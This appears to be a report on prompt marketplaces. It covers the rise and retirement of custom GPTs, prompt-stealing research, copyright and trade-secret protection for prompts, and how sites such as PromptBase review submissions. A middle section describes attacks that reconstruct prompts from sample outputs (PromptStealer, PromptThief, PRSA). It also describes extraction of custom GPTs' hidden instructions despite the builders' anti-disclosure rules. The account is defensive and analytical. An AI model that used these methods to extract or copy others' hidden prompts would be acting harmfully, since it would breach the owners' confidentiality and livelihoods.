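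The 3 million figure overstates the choice on offer. *GPTs Window Shopping* used a collection of 334,000 GPTs, about a ninth of that number, and describes the collection as large and representative. Many of the others were probably for private use. Most public ones had few users. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) covered two stores and found that more than 80% of the apps in each had fewer than 100 conversations, while a very small number had over 10,000.

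OpenAI said it would launch the payment programme in the first quarter of 2024, starting with builders in the United States and paying them according to how much people used their GPTs. It began a test but never opened the programme to builders in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's launches program to pay developers based on usage* reported that OpenAI disclosed neither the participants nor the terms of the test. According to OpenAI's FAQ, which a user quotes in the forum thread *What is the status with GPT store revenue share*, OpenAI limited the test to a select group of American builders with popular GPTs and accepted no others. When the builder of a top-rated GPT asked in another thread, *Monetizing Custom GPTS*, how to make money from it, one reply was that revenue sharing was for "selected partners only, and no more".

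OpenAI is now retiring GPTs. It first stopped personal accounts from creating and publishing new ones, while organisations' workspaces could still make them, according to its *Creating and editing GPTs*. It announced the full retirement on 11 September 2026 in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Creation ended in affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October. *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date. Workspaces with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027, as do those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

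The retirement covers all ChatGPT plans, but the detailed dates are for Enterprise customers. OpenAI tells other users to follow the notices in their own accounts. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public GPT made in an affected Enterprise workspace follows that workspace's timetable, even for people who use it from personal accounts. Those people may not get access to the replacement.

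Plugins, which combine instructions, reference files and connected apps, are replacing custom GPTs. When an organisation migrates a custom GPT, its instructions become skills and its uploaded files become reference documents, according to França (2026), in *Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados*. The original then becomes read-only until its retirement date. Google is also retiring Gems, its equivalent of custom GPTs. Komando (2026), in *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems*, puts both retirements in December, but Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills* says Google will retire Gems from March 2027.

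### Did better models make custom GPTs unnecessary?

One builder in the forum thread *GPTs updates. What can we expect in the future?* thinks that ordinary ChatGPT could already do much of what custom GPTs did, and that for the rest people used AI to write the software they wanted. Many custom GPTs were probably little more than a short instruction that users could have typed themselves, and these would have lost their value as models improved.

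Better models may explain why custom GPTs never recovered, but not why they started so weakly. The finding that most GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations dates from early 2024, within months of their launch and before the models had improved much. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) found that the creation of new GPTs slowed after 19 January 2024, nine days after the store opened.

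The same study suggests that the market was saturated, or that builders lost interest because they couldn't earn money. Lack of money probably didn't cause a slowdown in January, when OpenAI was still promising to pay builders by the end of March, but it could well have discouraged them later. A burst of curiosity fits the early pattern better, since *GPTs Window Shopping* found that the creation of GPTs closely followed OpenAI's two big announcements about the store.

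Builders in the forum thread had two other explanations. Some said ordinary users couldn't find good GPTs. Others said people liked building GPTs for themselves and rarely used anyone else's. The second explanation would fit the gap between the 3 million GPTs people made and the much smaller number in public collections.

OpenAI is moving packaged instructions into skills, which also suggests they aren't obsolete, since it would have no reason to do this if the models no longer needed them. França presents the change as a way to bring ChatGPT's customisation together in one structure. Only tests can show whether elaborate instructions still improve results. The store can't show whether people would have paid for the instructions, because builders could never charge for them.

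The OpenAI Marketplace, announced in beta on 29 September 2026, lets partner companies sell their software, but it isn't meant for people who sell prompts. Eligible enterprise customers can put part of the money they have committed to OpenAI towards partners' software. Each customer signs a contract with the partner and gets an invoice from it, and there is no self-service checkout.

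## Protecting a prompt from copying

Sample outputs help to sell a prompt, but anyone can study them and try to work out the prompt without paying for it. The icon template would be easy to copy this way. Someone who saw a clay koala and a clay lighthouse, both on white and from the same angle, could write a similar prompt in a minute or two.

Marketplace rules can make the samples more revealing. PromptBase declines a listing if its examples look too much alike, because buyers need to see the style on different subjects. That variety also shows a copier which features stay the same across the pictures, and those are the ones the template fixes. PromptBase also declines prompts that it thinks people could quickly reproduce from the title or the samples, but it uses the icon template as a model submission, so its standard can't be very strict.

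Researchers call this kind of copying "prompt stealing". A copier rarely needs the exact wording, because a different prompt that does the same job is enough to avoid paying for the original or to sell a rival version.

### Inferring a prompt from a picture

Shen and colleagues made the first large study of the problem in 2023. They trained their program, PromptStealer, on 80% of the 61,467 prompt-picture pairs they had collected from Lexica and kept the rest for testing. A captioning model in the program describes the subject of a picture. A second part scores each of 7,672 modifiers against the picture and keeps those that score above 0.6 out of 1. The program then joins the subject and the modifiers into one prompt.

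A list that long is enough because people reuse the same phrases. Only about one in ten of the 77,616 different modifiers in the Lexica prompts appeared more than ten times.

The best rival was CLIP Interrogator, an open-source tool that tries combinations of modifiers until the match with the picture stops improving. It uses CLIP, a model that turns words and pictures into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meaning. Shen and colleagues also used CLIP for two of their four measures.

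| Measure | What it compares | PromptStealer | CLIP Interrogator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | The meaning of the original and stolen prompts | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Modifier similarity | Modifiers in both prompts, as a share of all those in either | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Image similarity | The content and look of the original picture and of new ones made with the stolen prompt | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Pixel similarity | The colour values at each point of those pictures | 0.90 | 0.89 |

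A modifier score of 0.43 can mean that the stolen prompt contains more than half of the original's modifiers. If each prompt had ten modifiers and they shared six, the score would be six out of fourteen, or 0.43. The measure also counts only exact matches, so "digital art" gets no credit for "digital painting". The pixel score is close to useless here, since an ordinary captioning model that ignored style also got 0.89.

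Two people also rated how similar the pictures looked on a five-point scale. PromptStealer averaged 4.45 and CLIP Interrogator 2.95, but the raters saw only ten of the original pictures. Shen and colleagues then tried ten prompts from PromptBase and another marketplace, PromptDB. PromptStealer found fewer of the sellers' words, with its modifier score falling to 0.22, but its pictures still looked much like the originals and were rated 4.05 for similarity.

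Sellers who show several samples make the attack easier. When Shen and colleagues combined the results from several pictures made with the same prompt, semantic similarity rose from 0.70 to 0.77. A human copier can also correct obvious mistakes, such as the wrong breed of dog.

### What newer attacks recover

PromptStealer is now mainly of historical interest. Its training data came from early versions of Stable Diffusion, and it can only find modifiers on a fixed list. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* criticises earlier attacks for this fixed vocabulary and for needing separate training for each image model.

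Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, retested PromptStealer on 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Lexica and found that it was less successful than it had seemed. It scored 0.69 for recovering the meaning of the prompts, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. But the pictures made with its prompts were hardly closer to the originals, scoring 0.75 against 0.74 for GPT-4o. Many of the modifiers it recovered evidently had little effect on the pictures.

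Their own program, PromptThief, uses an open model that can read pictures. They trained the model on the Lexica pairs, then rewarded it for prompts close to the originals in meaning and wording. For each new picture, the model makes ten sets of suggestions for the subject and modifiers. PromptThief tries the subjects in the image model the seller used and keeps the one whose picture best matches the original's style. It accepts any modifier that appears in more than half of the suggestions and tests the others by adding them one at a time.

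Deng and colleagues tested it on prompts from PromptBase and another site, PromptHero. Their style measure covers colour, texture and artistic manner and is designed to exclude the image's subject.

| Image model and attack | Prompt meaning | Image similarity | Style similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4: PromptThief | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4: PromptStealer | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
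| Stable Diffusion 1.4: GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| DALL·E: PromptThief | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| DALL·E: PromptStealer | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| DALL·E: GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

PromptThief needs 30 to 67 trial pictures per prompt, which takes under four minutes and costs about $0.27. Deng and colleagues compare that with an average marketplace price of $3.99, but leave out about $357 for training. At a saving of $3.72 per prompt, a thief would have to copy 97 prompts to recover the training cost, so buying is cheaper for someone who wants a single prompt. The attack saves money for people who copy in bulk or get the trained program from somebody else.

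A template also has to work on new subjects. When Deng and colleagues swapped in other people, such as an elderly man, PromptThief's style score on the Lexica pictures fell from 0.63 to 0.51–0.53, and PromptStealer's fell from 0.46 to 0.22–0.27. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing* (2025) addresses this problem with a method meant to infer the reusable template from a few public samples.

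Randomness also makes image prompts harder to copy. An image model starts from random noise, set by a number called the seed, and the same prompt gives a different picture with each seed. If a trial picture doesn't match the sample, the copier can't easily tell whether the prompt or the seed is wrong. The attack in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) therefore recovers the seed too. In one of the paper's examples, this produced a prompt that correctly began with a dog, while an attack without the seed produced one about an alien.

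PromptThief does worst on realistic photographs. It often gave only "cinematic lighting" where the original prompt described the lighting in detail, and in one case it missed a bookshelf in the background. Sellers of long, descriptive prompts may therefore be safer than sellers of short lists of styles. But these tests used old models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (from 2022) and GPT-4o. A copier today can show the sample to a much better model than GPT-4o, so the published scores probably understate the current risk.

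People can also copy prompts by eye. In *Promptly Yours?* (2024), Khoi Trinh and colleagues asked people to infer prompts from AI-generated pictures, and also used a language model to combine these guesses with those of AI tools. Both methods produced pictures similar to the originals, though neither did as well as the original prompt. Buying the prompt therefore still gives a better match, but perhaps not enough to matter to someone who only needs a rough likeness.

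### Copying text prompts and custom GPTs

Text prompts are harder to infer because a sample output mixes the prompt's instructions with the user's material. In *PRSA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a template for advertising copy that asks for a casual tone, an attractive title, emoji and tags. When they showed GPT-3.5 a sample advertisement for a mobile phone and asked for the prompt behind it, the model produced a request for engaging copy for a mobile phone. This prompt left out the casual tone, emoji and tags, and it could not be used for other products.

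Their program, also called PRSA, tries to correct both faults. For each category, such as email or travel, they collected about 50 public prompts and had a language model guess each one from its output. By comparing the results, the program identified which features the model tends to miss in that category, such as tone or structure. When attacking a new prompt, it prompts the model to look for those features. It then finds words in the guess closely related to the sample's subject and replaces them with blanks.

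Yang and colleagues tested PRSA, an attack that copies a prompt using its sample output, on 360 prompts they bought on PromptBase, ten for GPT-3.5 and ten for GPT-4 in each of 18 categories. They gave PRSA only each prompt's category and one sample output with its input. They counted an attack as successful if the copy's outputs were close enough to the original's in meaning, grammar and structure.

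| Target | PRSA's success rate | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 180 PromptBase prompts for GPT-3.5 | 31.7% | 8.3% |
| 180 PromptBase prompts for GPT-4 | 46.1% | 17.8% |
| 100 popular custom GPTs | 52% | 39% |

PRSA copied 140 of the 360 prompts. Even counting the 220 failed attempts, each successful copy cost at most about an eighth of the average price of a prompt.

The result for custom GPTs suggests that a prompt can be copied even when customers can use it without seeing it. All 100 builders had added instructions against revealing the prompt. These gave some protection against PLEAK, a program that tries to make an application disclose its instructions, which succeeded on 31 of the 100 GPTs. PRSA could get around them by asking ordinary questions and studying the answers. It copied Math, a GPT with more than a million conversations, including a hidden joke that Math's description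 didn't mention. Typing 4 in calculator mode starts a story told in pictures made of text characters. Math's developer confirmed the copy.

Hosting a prompt protects its text from casual copying, but customers still see how the prompt behaves and may be able to extract the text. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes extracting system prompts as easy and reports that attackers could get around every existing safeguard.

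Tan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts*, are more doubtful about the threat. Some earlier attacks had done well on prompts that researchers had compiled for training models, such as "What are the three primary colors?" The prompts in one of these collections averaged 14 words. Tan and colleagues used longer prompts, averaging 77 words, that people had shared on sites such as Reddit, AIPRM and FlowGPT.

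The study scored the attacks with METEOR, which measures how closely two texts match word by word, from 0 to 1. The best of three existing attacks scored 0.207 for recovering the prompt. The study's own method, which repeatedly revises a guess after comparing its output with the original, raised this to 0.253. It did better at reproducing the output, scoring 0.440. The recovered prompts often contained details specific to the sample output, because a single output doesn't show how general the prompt was.

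These findings are compatible with PRSA's. A copier can often get similar results with different wording, so a low METEOR score means little to a seller whose customers only want the results. Tan and colleagues' point about generality matters more, because a copied template that works for only one subject is worth much less than one that works for many.

Some prompts are also harder to copy than others. Yang and colleagues expect PRSA to fail when an output mostly reflects the user's own material. A prompt for summarising contracts should therefore be harder to copy than one for writing advertisements, since most of the summary comes from the contract. All of these results come from older models, and a current model would probably make better guesses.

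### Protecting the samples

Shen and colleagues reported their findings to PromptBase, which responded by launching a watermark editor for sellers. The researchers didn't test how well visible watermarks work. A watermark discourages people from reusing a picture but doesn't hide its style. Sellers also can't add one before submitting a prompt, because PromptBase requires unedited samples, with no added text, filters or cropping.

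Shen and colleagues' PromptShield makes tiny, invisible changes to a picture so that the attacking program, PromptStealer, can no longer detect from its style which artists the prompt named. They left the subject alone because a copier can easily correct a wrong subject, whereas missing modifiers, such as artists' names, are hard to spot. They chose artists' names because these strongly affect the style and because hiding them also protects the artists' intellectual property. PromptStealer's score for recovering the names fell from 0.49 to 0.06, and human viewers' similarity rating fell from 4.45 to 1.85.

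PromptShield only works this well if the seller has a copy of the attacking program and can calculate changes to the picture that defeat it. Changes that Shen and colleagues designed against CLIP Interrogator gave little protection from PromptStealer. A thief can also retrain the attacking program on altered pictures. Deng and colleagues' own version of this defence lowered PromptThief's image similarity only from 0.89 to 0.85 or 0.86, and retraining brought it back to 0.88.

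Sellers of text prompts can hide part of the sample output. Yang and colleagues found that obscuring half of it reduced PRSA's similarity scores for meaning and grammar by more than 20%. But obscuring more than 30% made the text hard to read, and buyers need to read the sample. Showing one short, complete result may be a better compromise, though none of these studies tested it.

### Proving that someone copied a prompt

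A seller who can't prevent copying might still want to prove it afterwards. One technique for text prompts adds trigger words that leave a statistical pattern in the outputs. Yang and colleagues marked prompts from six categories this way and copied them with PRSA, but couldn't confirm the pattern in any category. PRSA rewords a prompt while keeping its function, so the trigger words don't survive.

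For image prompts, Deng and colleagues trained a detector to recognise features associated with a prompt's most valuable modifiers. It was right 95% of the time on pictures from PromptStealer's copies and 89% on PromptThief's, falling to 77% after cropping. They recommend it as practical protection, but its accuracy fell to 71% when they trained PromptThief to avoid it, and to 61% when they put more weight on avoiding it. Guessing would be right about half the time on an even mix of pictures. Altering the samples as well made the detector much worse, so sellers can't simply combine the two defences.

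A more basic weakness of the detector as evidence is that someone who arrived at the same style independently could set it off, because the mark Deng and colleagues describe consists of features of the style itself. A seller would benefit from keeping dated drafts of the prompt, which at least show who had it first.

### What a marketplace can police

PromptBase uses AI to compare each submission with the prompts already on sale, and bans people who try to upload somebody else's. The check covers the text of the prompt, so two sellers can both offer prompts for animal videos if they wrote different ones. It works best against the simplest kind of theft, buying a prompt and relisting it.

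A reconstructed prompt is harder to catch because its wording is different. PromptBase therefore also prohibits sellers from systematically recreating other people's prompts with minor changes, even when only the ideas are the same. A reviewer has to judge whether a seller is doing this, and some overlap is innocent because many people will think of a prompt for product photographs. PromptBase doesn't publish how often its check misses copies or flags original work.

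PromptBase also prohibits prompts from public sources, such as YouTube or a free library, unless the submitter was the first to share them. It admits that it can't check the source of every prompt, and it may remove one after approving it. Sellers who find a copy can report it by email. These measures don't help with copies on other sites. If someone sells a PDF of 50 stolen prompts on Gumroad, PromptBase doesn't check it, and the original seller would have to complain to Gumroad and may need to rely on the law.

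### Rights in the prompt

According to PromptBase's guide for buyers, each purchase comes with a perpetual, worldwide licence for commercial use, so a designer who buys the icon template can keep using it in paid work. But Shen and colleagues report that the marketplace's terms leave the template as the seller's intellectual property. The seller can also license it to the designer's competitors, so the designer shouldn't promise a client an exclusive style.

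A licence mainly binds the people who accept it. It may give the seller a claim against a buyer who resells the prompt, but it is less useful against a stranger who found the prompt on a forum. The seller would then need a right that applies to everyone, and copyright is the obvious candidate.

Copyright protects original expression. In the United States it doesn't cover ideas, methods or short phrases, so it excludes much of what makes a prompt valuable. In its 2023 guidance on registering works with AI-generated material, the US Copyright Office accepted that some prompts may be creative enough to qualify. A two-page prompt with its own explanations and examples has a much better chance than a subject followed by "highly detailed, 8k, sharp focus". In a case reported in 2025, the Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai refused protection to a set of prompts of the shorter kind, written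 for the image model Midjourney, because they merely listed elements and styles and so lacked originality.

Even a prompt that qualifies for copyright gets limited protection, because copyright covers the wording and leaves others free to write their own prompt for the same task. Shen and colleagues argue that prompt stealing infringes intellectual property, since prompts take real effort to write and belong to their writers under the marketplaces' terms. But effort alone doesn't earn copyright in the United States, and a website's terms can't create it. On the marketplace prompts, PromptStealer's copies shared few modifiers with the originals, and many common modifiers are stock phrases that nobody owns. A seller would have a far stronger case against someone who pasted the whole prompt into a PDF.

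### Rights in the output

Owning a prompt does not by itself give someone copyright in its output. The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025) that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. A designer with a valid licence for an icon prompt template might therefore have no copyright in a koala drawn with it, and a rival could copy the koala without seeing the prompt. The designer can still claim copyright in their own creative changes to the picture, or in their arrangement of a set of pictures.

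In 2023, by contrast, the Beijing Internet Court treated a Stable Diffusion picture as the user's work because the user's choices of prompts and settings showed enough original thought. Taken with the Shanghai case, this means one Chinese court may protect a picture even if another would not protect the prompt behind it. Someone who sells internationally can't count on either right existing in every country.

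### Secret prompts and public ones

Trade secret law can protect a prompt that isn't original enough for copyright. In the United States, the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because other people don't know it. A company's hidden system prompt could meet both conditions. A template that anyone can buy for $4.99 is much less likely to qualify, unless buyers must keep it confidential.

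Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. Inferring a prompt from public samples probably qualifies, but lying to get access or breaking an agreement could make the copying unlawful. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in a Massachusetts federal court. It accused Pathway of using false credentials to get into the service and then trying to extract its system prompt. These allegations don't establish that a system prompt is a trade secret.

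Contributors to open collections give up these rights on purpose. Under CC0, a standard public-domain dedication, they waive their copyright as far as the law allows, and anyone may then copy, change or sell the text without giving credit. The waiver is permanent, so a contributor who later sees the prompt in a paid pack has no copyright claim. For a prompt that copyright wouldn't have protected, CC0 mainly removes doubt about whether others may use it.

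Contributors to a public-domain prompt library can waive only their own rights. If someone adds a paid PromptBase prompt to the library, the prompt's author keeps whatever rights they had, and people who reuse it in good faith could still face a complaint. Copying prompts from a public-domain library into a paid pack is usually legal.

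## Reviewing a prompt before it is listed

A marketplace can exclude copied prompts and still list many bad ones. PromptBase's submission guidelines describe how its staff test each prompt and why they might reject it.

### What the seller sends

A seller submitting an image prompt to PromptBase must include the template, nine pictures made with it, and the filled-in prompt behind each picture. Text prompts need four example outputs. PromptBase set these numbers because sellers had been putting examples in their written instructions, some including several and others none. The template needs at least one blank, unless it is a "random generator" that produces a new subject in the same style on every run, such as a prompt for wallpaper patterns.

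The seller also supplies a test prompt, which is the template with every blank filled in. For the icon template, "koala" would replace the keyword. Staff run the test prompt exactly as written. A seller who instead writes an instruction to replace the keyword with "koala" will fail, because the instruction itself goes into the image model.

For some models, PromptBase also asks for a verification link, which opens the model's own page for one of the examples. The prompt, picture, any reference image and model version on that page must match the submission. In 2022, according to The Batch, PromptBase ran a reverse image search to catch pictures that hadn't come from the submitted prompt. Such a search can find only pictures already online elsewhere, whereas the link shows which prompt made the picture.

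Staff then compare their own result with the seller's examples. They expect the pictures to be very similar but not identical, since image models vary from run to run.

### Why PromptBase refuses prompts

| Reason | Example or test | What the rule protects | Can the seller fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use | Staff can't see who would buy it | Buyers' money | No |
| Too specific | 3D doctor animals with moustaches | The catalogue, from near-duplicates | Yes, with more blanks and new examples |
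| Unstable style | Food that comes out as a photograph, then a cartoon | Buyers' trust in the examples | Yes, by refining the wording |
| Failed test | Staff's result doesn't resemble the examples | Buyers, and other sellers' sales | Yes; often the seller uploaded the wrong prompt |
| Guessable | "a video of a [dog]" | Buyers, from paying for what they could type | Usually not |
| Mass-generated by AI | Signs of automated writing | The site's reputation | No, but the seller can dispute the finding |

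The rule against specific prompts includes a rough limit of three ideas per prompt. PromptBase suggests turning the moustachioed doctors into "3D animals with jobs", which combines three broad ideas. The rule also saves staff time, because otherwise a seller could submit green-haired, blue-haired and red-haired wizards as three separate products.

PromptBase also refuses long prompts when a much simpler one would work at least as well. This rule and the one on guessable prompts are the closest the review comes to considering whether a template works better than a prompt the buyer could have written. Staff apply both rules by judgement, and the guidelines don't mention running a simple prompt for comparison.

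PromptBase also requires prompts to be in English, partly because it says most models work best in English. This rule excludes some working prompts. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (*Prompts in the Wild*, 2026) collected 57,640 prompts from software on GitHub and found that about 8% contained no English.

### One submission from start to finish

Suppose a seller submits a prompt that draws a lighthouse with one wall cut away to show the rooms, in the style of an old children's encyclopedia. The prompt has no blanks for buyers to fill in, and it comes with nine example pictures, all of lighthouses. PromptBase refuses it because it is too specific and the examples are too similar.

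The seller replaces "lighthouse" with [BUILDING], makes example pictures of a windmill, a castle and seven other buildings, and submits the windmill version as the test prompt. This time the staff get a glossy computer rendering when they run it. The template asked for a "cutaway illustration" without mentioning ink or paper, and the seller had picked the nine best pictures out of forty as examples. PromptBase refuses the prompt again, for failing the test.

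The seller adds "pen-and-ink outlines, pale watercolour, cream paper" and runs the template until it gives the right style several times in a row. The examples and the verification link have to match the new wording, so the seller replaces those too. The output of the third test looks like the examples, and the template goes on sale.

The first refusal made the product useful to buyers who want a subject other than a lighthouse, and the second made its style more dependable. The staff still don't know what the prompt will produce when a buyer enters an untested subject, such as "submarine".

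### What the test misses

The staff test one input, chosen by the seller, on one date. If the cutaway template works for six buildings in ten, the seller probably knows which ones and will send one of those. If the staff instead chose three buildings at random, they would see at least one failure about four times in five. The nine examples are some evidence that the template works for a range of buildings, but the seller chose those as well.

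Sellers can also get an unreliable prompt listed by resubmitting it until it passes. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) points out that an author who keeps resubmitting a lightly edited skill will eventually get it past a registry's test. A prompt template that matches its examples in only one run out of three has about a 70% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A marketplace could address this by running a resubmitted prompt several times.

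Comparing a prompt's output with the seller's example is a weaker test for text. Staff can see that a contract summary has the same headings and length as the example, but they would have to read the contract to notice that the summary leaves out the termination clause. A template that makes the same mistake every time would still match its examples. The comparison also isn't designed to find hidden instructions, and it can't show whether the prompt will still work after the model changes.

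More thorough testing would take a lot of time. PromptBase reached 310,000 prompts in a little over four years, or about 200 accepted prompts a day. At five minutes each, checking those would take nearly 17 hours a day, plus the time spent on refused submissions.

### How other collections let prompts in

Free collections leave more of the testing to the contributor. Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, now prompts.chat, used to take new prompts as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. Its *Contribution Guidelines* told contributors to test a prompt first, and its *Add New Prompt* form had a box to tick to confirm that "the prompt works well". But a tick is only the contributor's word, and some contributors left it out. In 2024, the project's *Pull requests* page showed one proposed prompt with five of seven boxes ticked and another with none. Both were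 still waiting for a decision, so they don't show what the maintainers would accept.

People now add prompts through the prompts.chat website. Its *Terms of Service* promise no particular results and let administrators edit, hide or delete any prompt without notice. Its *Privacy Policy* says that nobody can remove a published prompt. This probably means that contributors can't insist on removal, because a January 2026 copy of the project's files records the deletion of a prompt for a "Senior Viral Content Strategist". Administrators can also mark a user as "verified" for consistently good contributions, though there are no strict criteria. Because the mark applies to the user, it doesn't show that anyone tested a given prompt.

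Some companies ask for more documentation. The submission form for the prompt repository run by Wolfram, a mathematical software company, includes sections for model settings, sample chats and examples in code. Each prompt has to work on its own and can't substantially repeat an existing one. Anthropic avoided having to review outside submissions by filling its library with its own examples. A company's staff should know their own model well, but they have a reason to choose tasks that show it at its best.

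### Votes, stars and download counts

Community sites publish prompts with little or no testing and let users rate them afterwards. FlowGPT users can give a prompt a thumbs up or down, according to Tools for Humans' *FlowGPT review*, an entry in a tool directory. Votes can cover many more inputs than a staff test because each voter tries their own. But most people vote on how an answer reads, so they may approve a prompt that produces a fluent contract summary with a missing clause.

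Usage counts show that people tried something. On skills.sh, a marketplace for agent skills, 58,311 of 133,149 skills had at least ten downloads a week, according to *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026). More than half had fewer than ten, which is too few to indicate much about their quality.

Stars can also mislead because GitHub users give them to a whole repository, the project folder that holds the files, so a weak skill has as many stars as the best one in its folder. *From Anatomy to Smells* narrowed its sample to skills from the most-starred repositories, which left 4,061 differently named skills from 241 repositories, an average of about 17 in each. SkillsMP shows stars while ClawHub shows downloads, so *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a security study of both, had to analyse popularity separately for each.

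Some skill marketplaces publish their own quality scores, but these barely distinguish between skills. Cao and colleagues found that SkillHub rated 81.9% of software skills "Good" for safety, 18.1% "Average" and none "Poor". The scores are based mainly on a skill's files and don't show how it performs on new tasks.

### Spelling and readability on GitHub

Automatic checks are much cheaper than running prompts. Li, Masri and colleagues (2025) recommend them in *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, a study of 24,800 English prompts from 92 repositories. The repositories dated from December 2021 to December 2023, had at least ten stars and held prompts without program code. The eight largest repositories contained 90.8% of the prompts, so the results mostly describe a few big collections from the early days of ChatGPT.

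About 10% of the prompts were exact duplicates. Most of these repeated a prompt in the same repository, which wastes the time of anyone browsing it. The other 661 repeated a prompt from a different repository, which could be a good sign, since people tend to copy prompts they like.

More than half of the prompts (55.2%) had at least one spelling error. The rate was 96.7% in repositories of prompts for working applications, 56.0% in general collections and 20.5% in teaching materials. Li and colleagues attribute the high rate for applications to the difficulty of maintaining long prompts and a lack of quality checks.

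Prompt length alone could explain nearly all of the difference in spelling-error rates between the three sources. The median prompt had 475 words in the application repositories, 46 in the collections and 13 in the teaching materials. If 56% of 46-word prompts contain an error, each word has about a 1.8% chance of containing one. At that rate, about 21% of 13-word prompts and almost all 475-word prompts would contain an error, which is close to what the study found. A marketplace that refused every prompt with a spelling error would therefore mainly refuse long prompts.

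For readability, Li and colleagues used the Flesch Reading Ease score, a formula designed for human readers:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier reading, and 80.1% of the prompts scored below 60, the lower limit for plain English. PromptBase's icon template would also fall below 60. With "koala" in the blank, it is a single string of 32 words and scores about 34, or college level, if a reader pronounces abbreviations such as "UHD" letter by letter. An image model can still process it easily.

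These measures may still be related to results. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which clearer prompts with fewer errors were associated with better outcomes when people used AI to resolve software issues, though careful writers may also produce better prompts in other ways. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it deliberately added errors to prompts and tested them on six models. Spelling errors did the most damage. Faulty prompts sometimes led a model to skip the translation or do extra work, such as trying to correct the text. But the choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic errors did. Spell-checking is therefore worth doing, but it can't replace running the prompt.

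### Refunds and ratings

Once a prompt is on sale, buyers test it on inputs that the seller didn't choose. PromptBase promises a full refund, "no questions asked", if a prompt doesn't work as advertised on its store page. Buyers still have to email the prompt's name, a short description of the problem and the outputs they got. PromptBase says it processes refunds within 24 hours.

Asking buyers for outputs when they claim a refund makes it a little harder to get the money back after reading a prompt. It also gives PromptBase free test results from customers, which could help it decide which prompts to check again. But few refunds wouldn't prove that buyers were happy, because some won't think $4.99 is worth the trouble of claiming.

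The guarantee also doesn't settle what happens when a buyer's subject differs from the examples. If the cutaway template works for windmills and castles but fails for submarines, it does what the examples show, but a buyer who wanted a submarine cannot use it.

PromptBase also points buyers to public ratings and reviews. Nobody seems to have published an independent analysis of these, so it isn't known whether they are inflated. The nearest comparison is a study of Fiverr, a site where people sell small services. *A Large-scale Analysis of the Marketplace Characteristics in Fiverr* (2016) found that most reviews were positive, especially for trivial services, and that about 8.9% of users had posted the same comment three times. Repeated comments may come from fake reviewers, or from busy customers who reuse a stock phrase such as "great work".

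The study also compared common words in reviews of Fiverr logo designs with those in reviews of electronics on Amazon. The Amazon reviews discussed the products' features, while the Fiverr reviews were mostly emotional. Part of the difference must come from comparing logos with electronics. Still, a review saying that a prompt "failed on two of my five contracts" is more useful to a buyer than a star rating, and a marketplace could ask reviewers which model they used and how many times they ran the prompt.

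### Mass-produced submissions

AI can write prompts in bulk, and each one takes staff time to review. PromptBase says, without giving figures, that it added its rule against mass-generated prompts because sellers were submitting more of them and customers were complaining. Staff look for signs of automated writing and will sometimes misjudge a prompt, so sellers can use their account page to dispute a refusal.

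prompts.chat used to accept AI-written prompts as long as contributors labelled them. It now bans the use of automated tools to create prompts in bulk. If an account looks abusive, administrators can limit it to five new prompts a day and hide them from public lists. The limit works even if nobody can tell who wrote a prompt. It is fairly generous, though, since five a day comes to 1,825 a year, nearly as many as the whole collection held in July 2026.

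Skill marketplaces have grown much faster. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites separate counts that put one marketplace at 15,082 listings in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. The counts may have used different methods, and neither shows how many of the skills were written by AI. If the growth was real, it came to almost 1,900 new listings a day, over nine times PromptBase's average.

AI-written instructions can be worse than none. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* cites a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which carefully selected skills raised an agent's average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. With skills it wrote for itself, an agent scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skill. This is a reason to test AI-written submissions, but not necessarily to ban them, because someone could draft a prompt with AI and then test and correct it.

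Marketplaces for other digital goods have the same problem. Adobe Stock, which sells pictures, may refuse several images made from one prompt if they differ only slightly, according to Adobe's *Distinct generative AI submission best practices*. CGTrader, which sells 3D models, has published sales figures. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'*, reports that one in six uploads was AI-generated, but that these models made up only 2.6% of sales and $1 of every $90 in revenue.

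Those figures exaggerate how far buyers avoid AI-generated models. CGTrader has more than two million models and had accepted AI-generated ones for only about a year, so most competing models had been on sale for longer. Customers' own experience is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction, since 20% had tried an AI-generated model and found it inadequate, while 5% had tried one and found that it worked well.

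## Testing whether a prompt works, and retesting when models change

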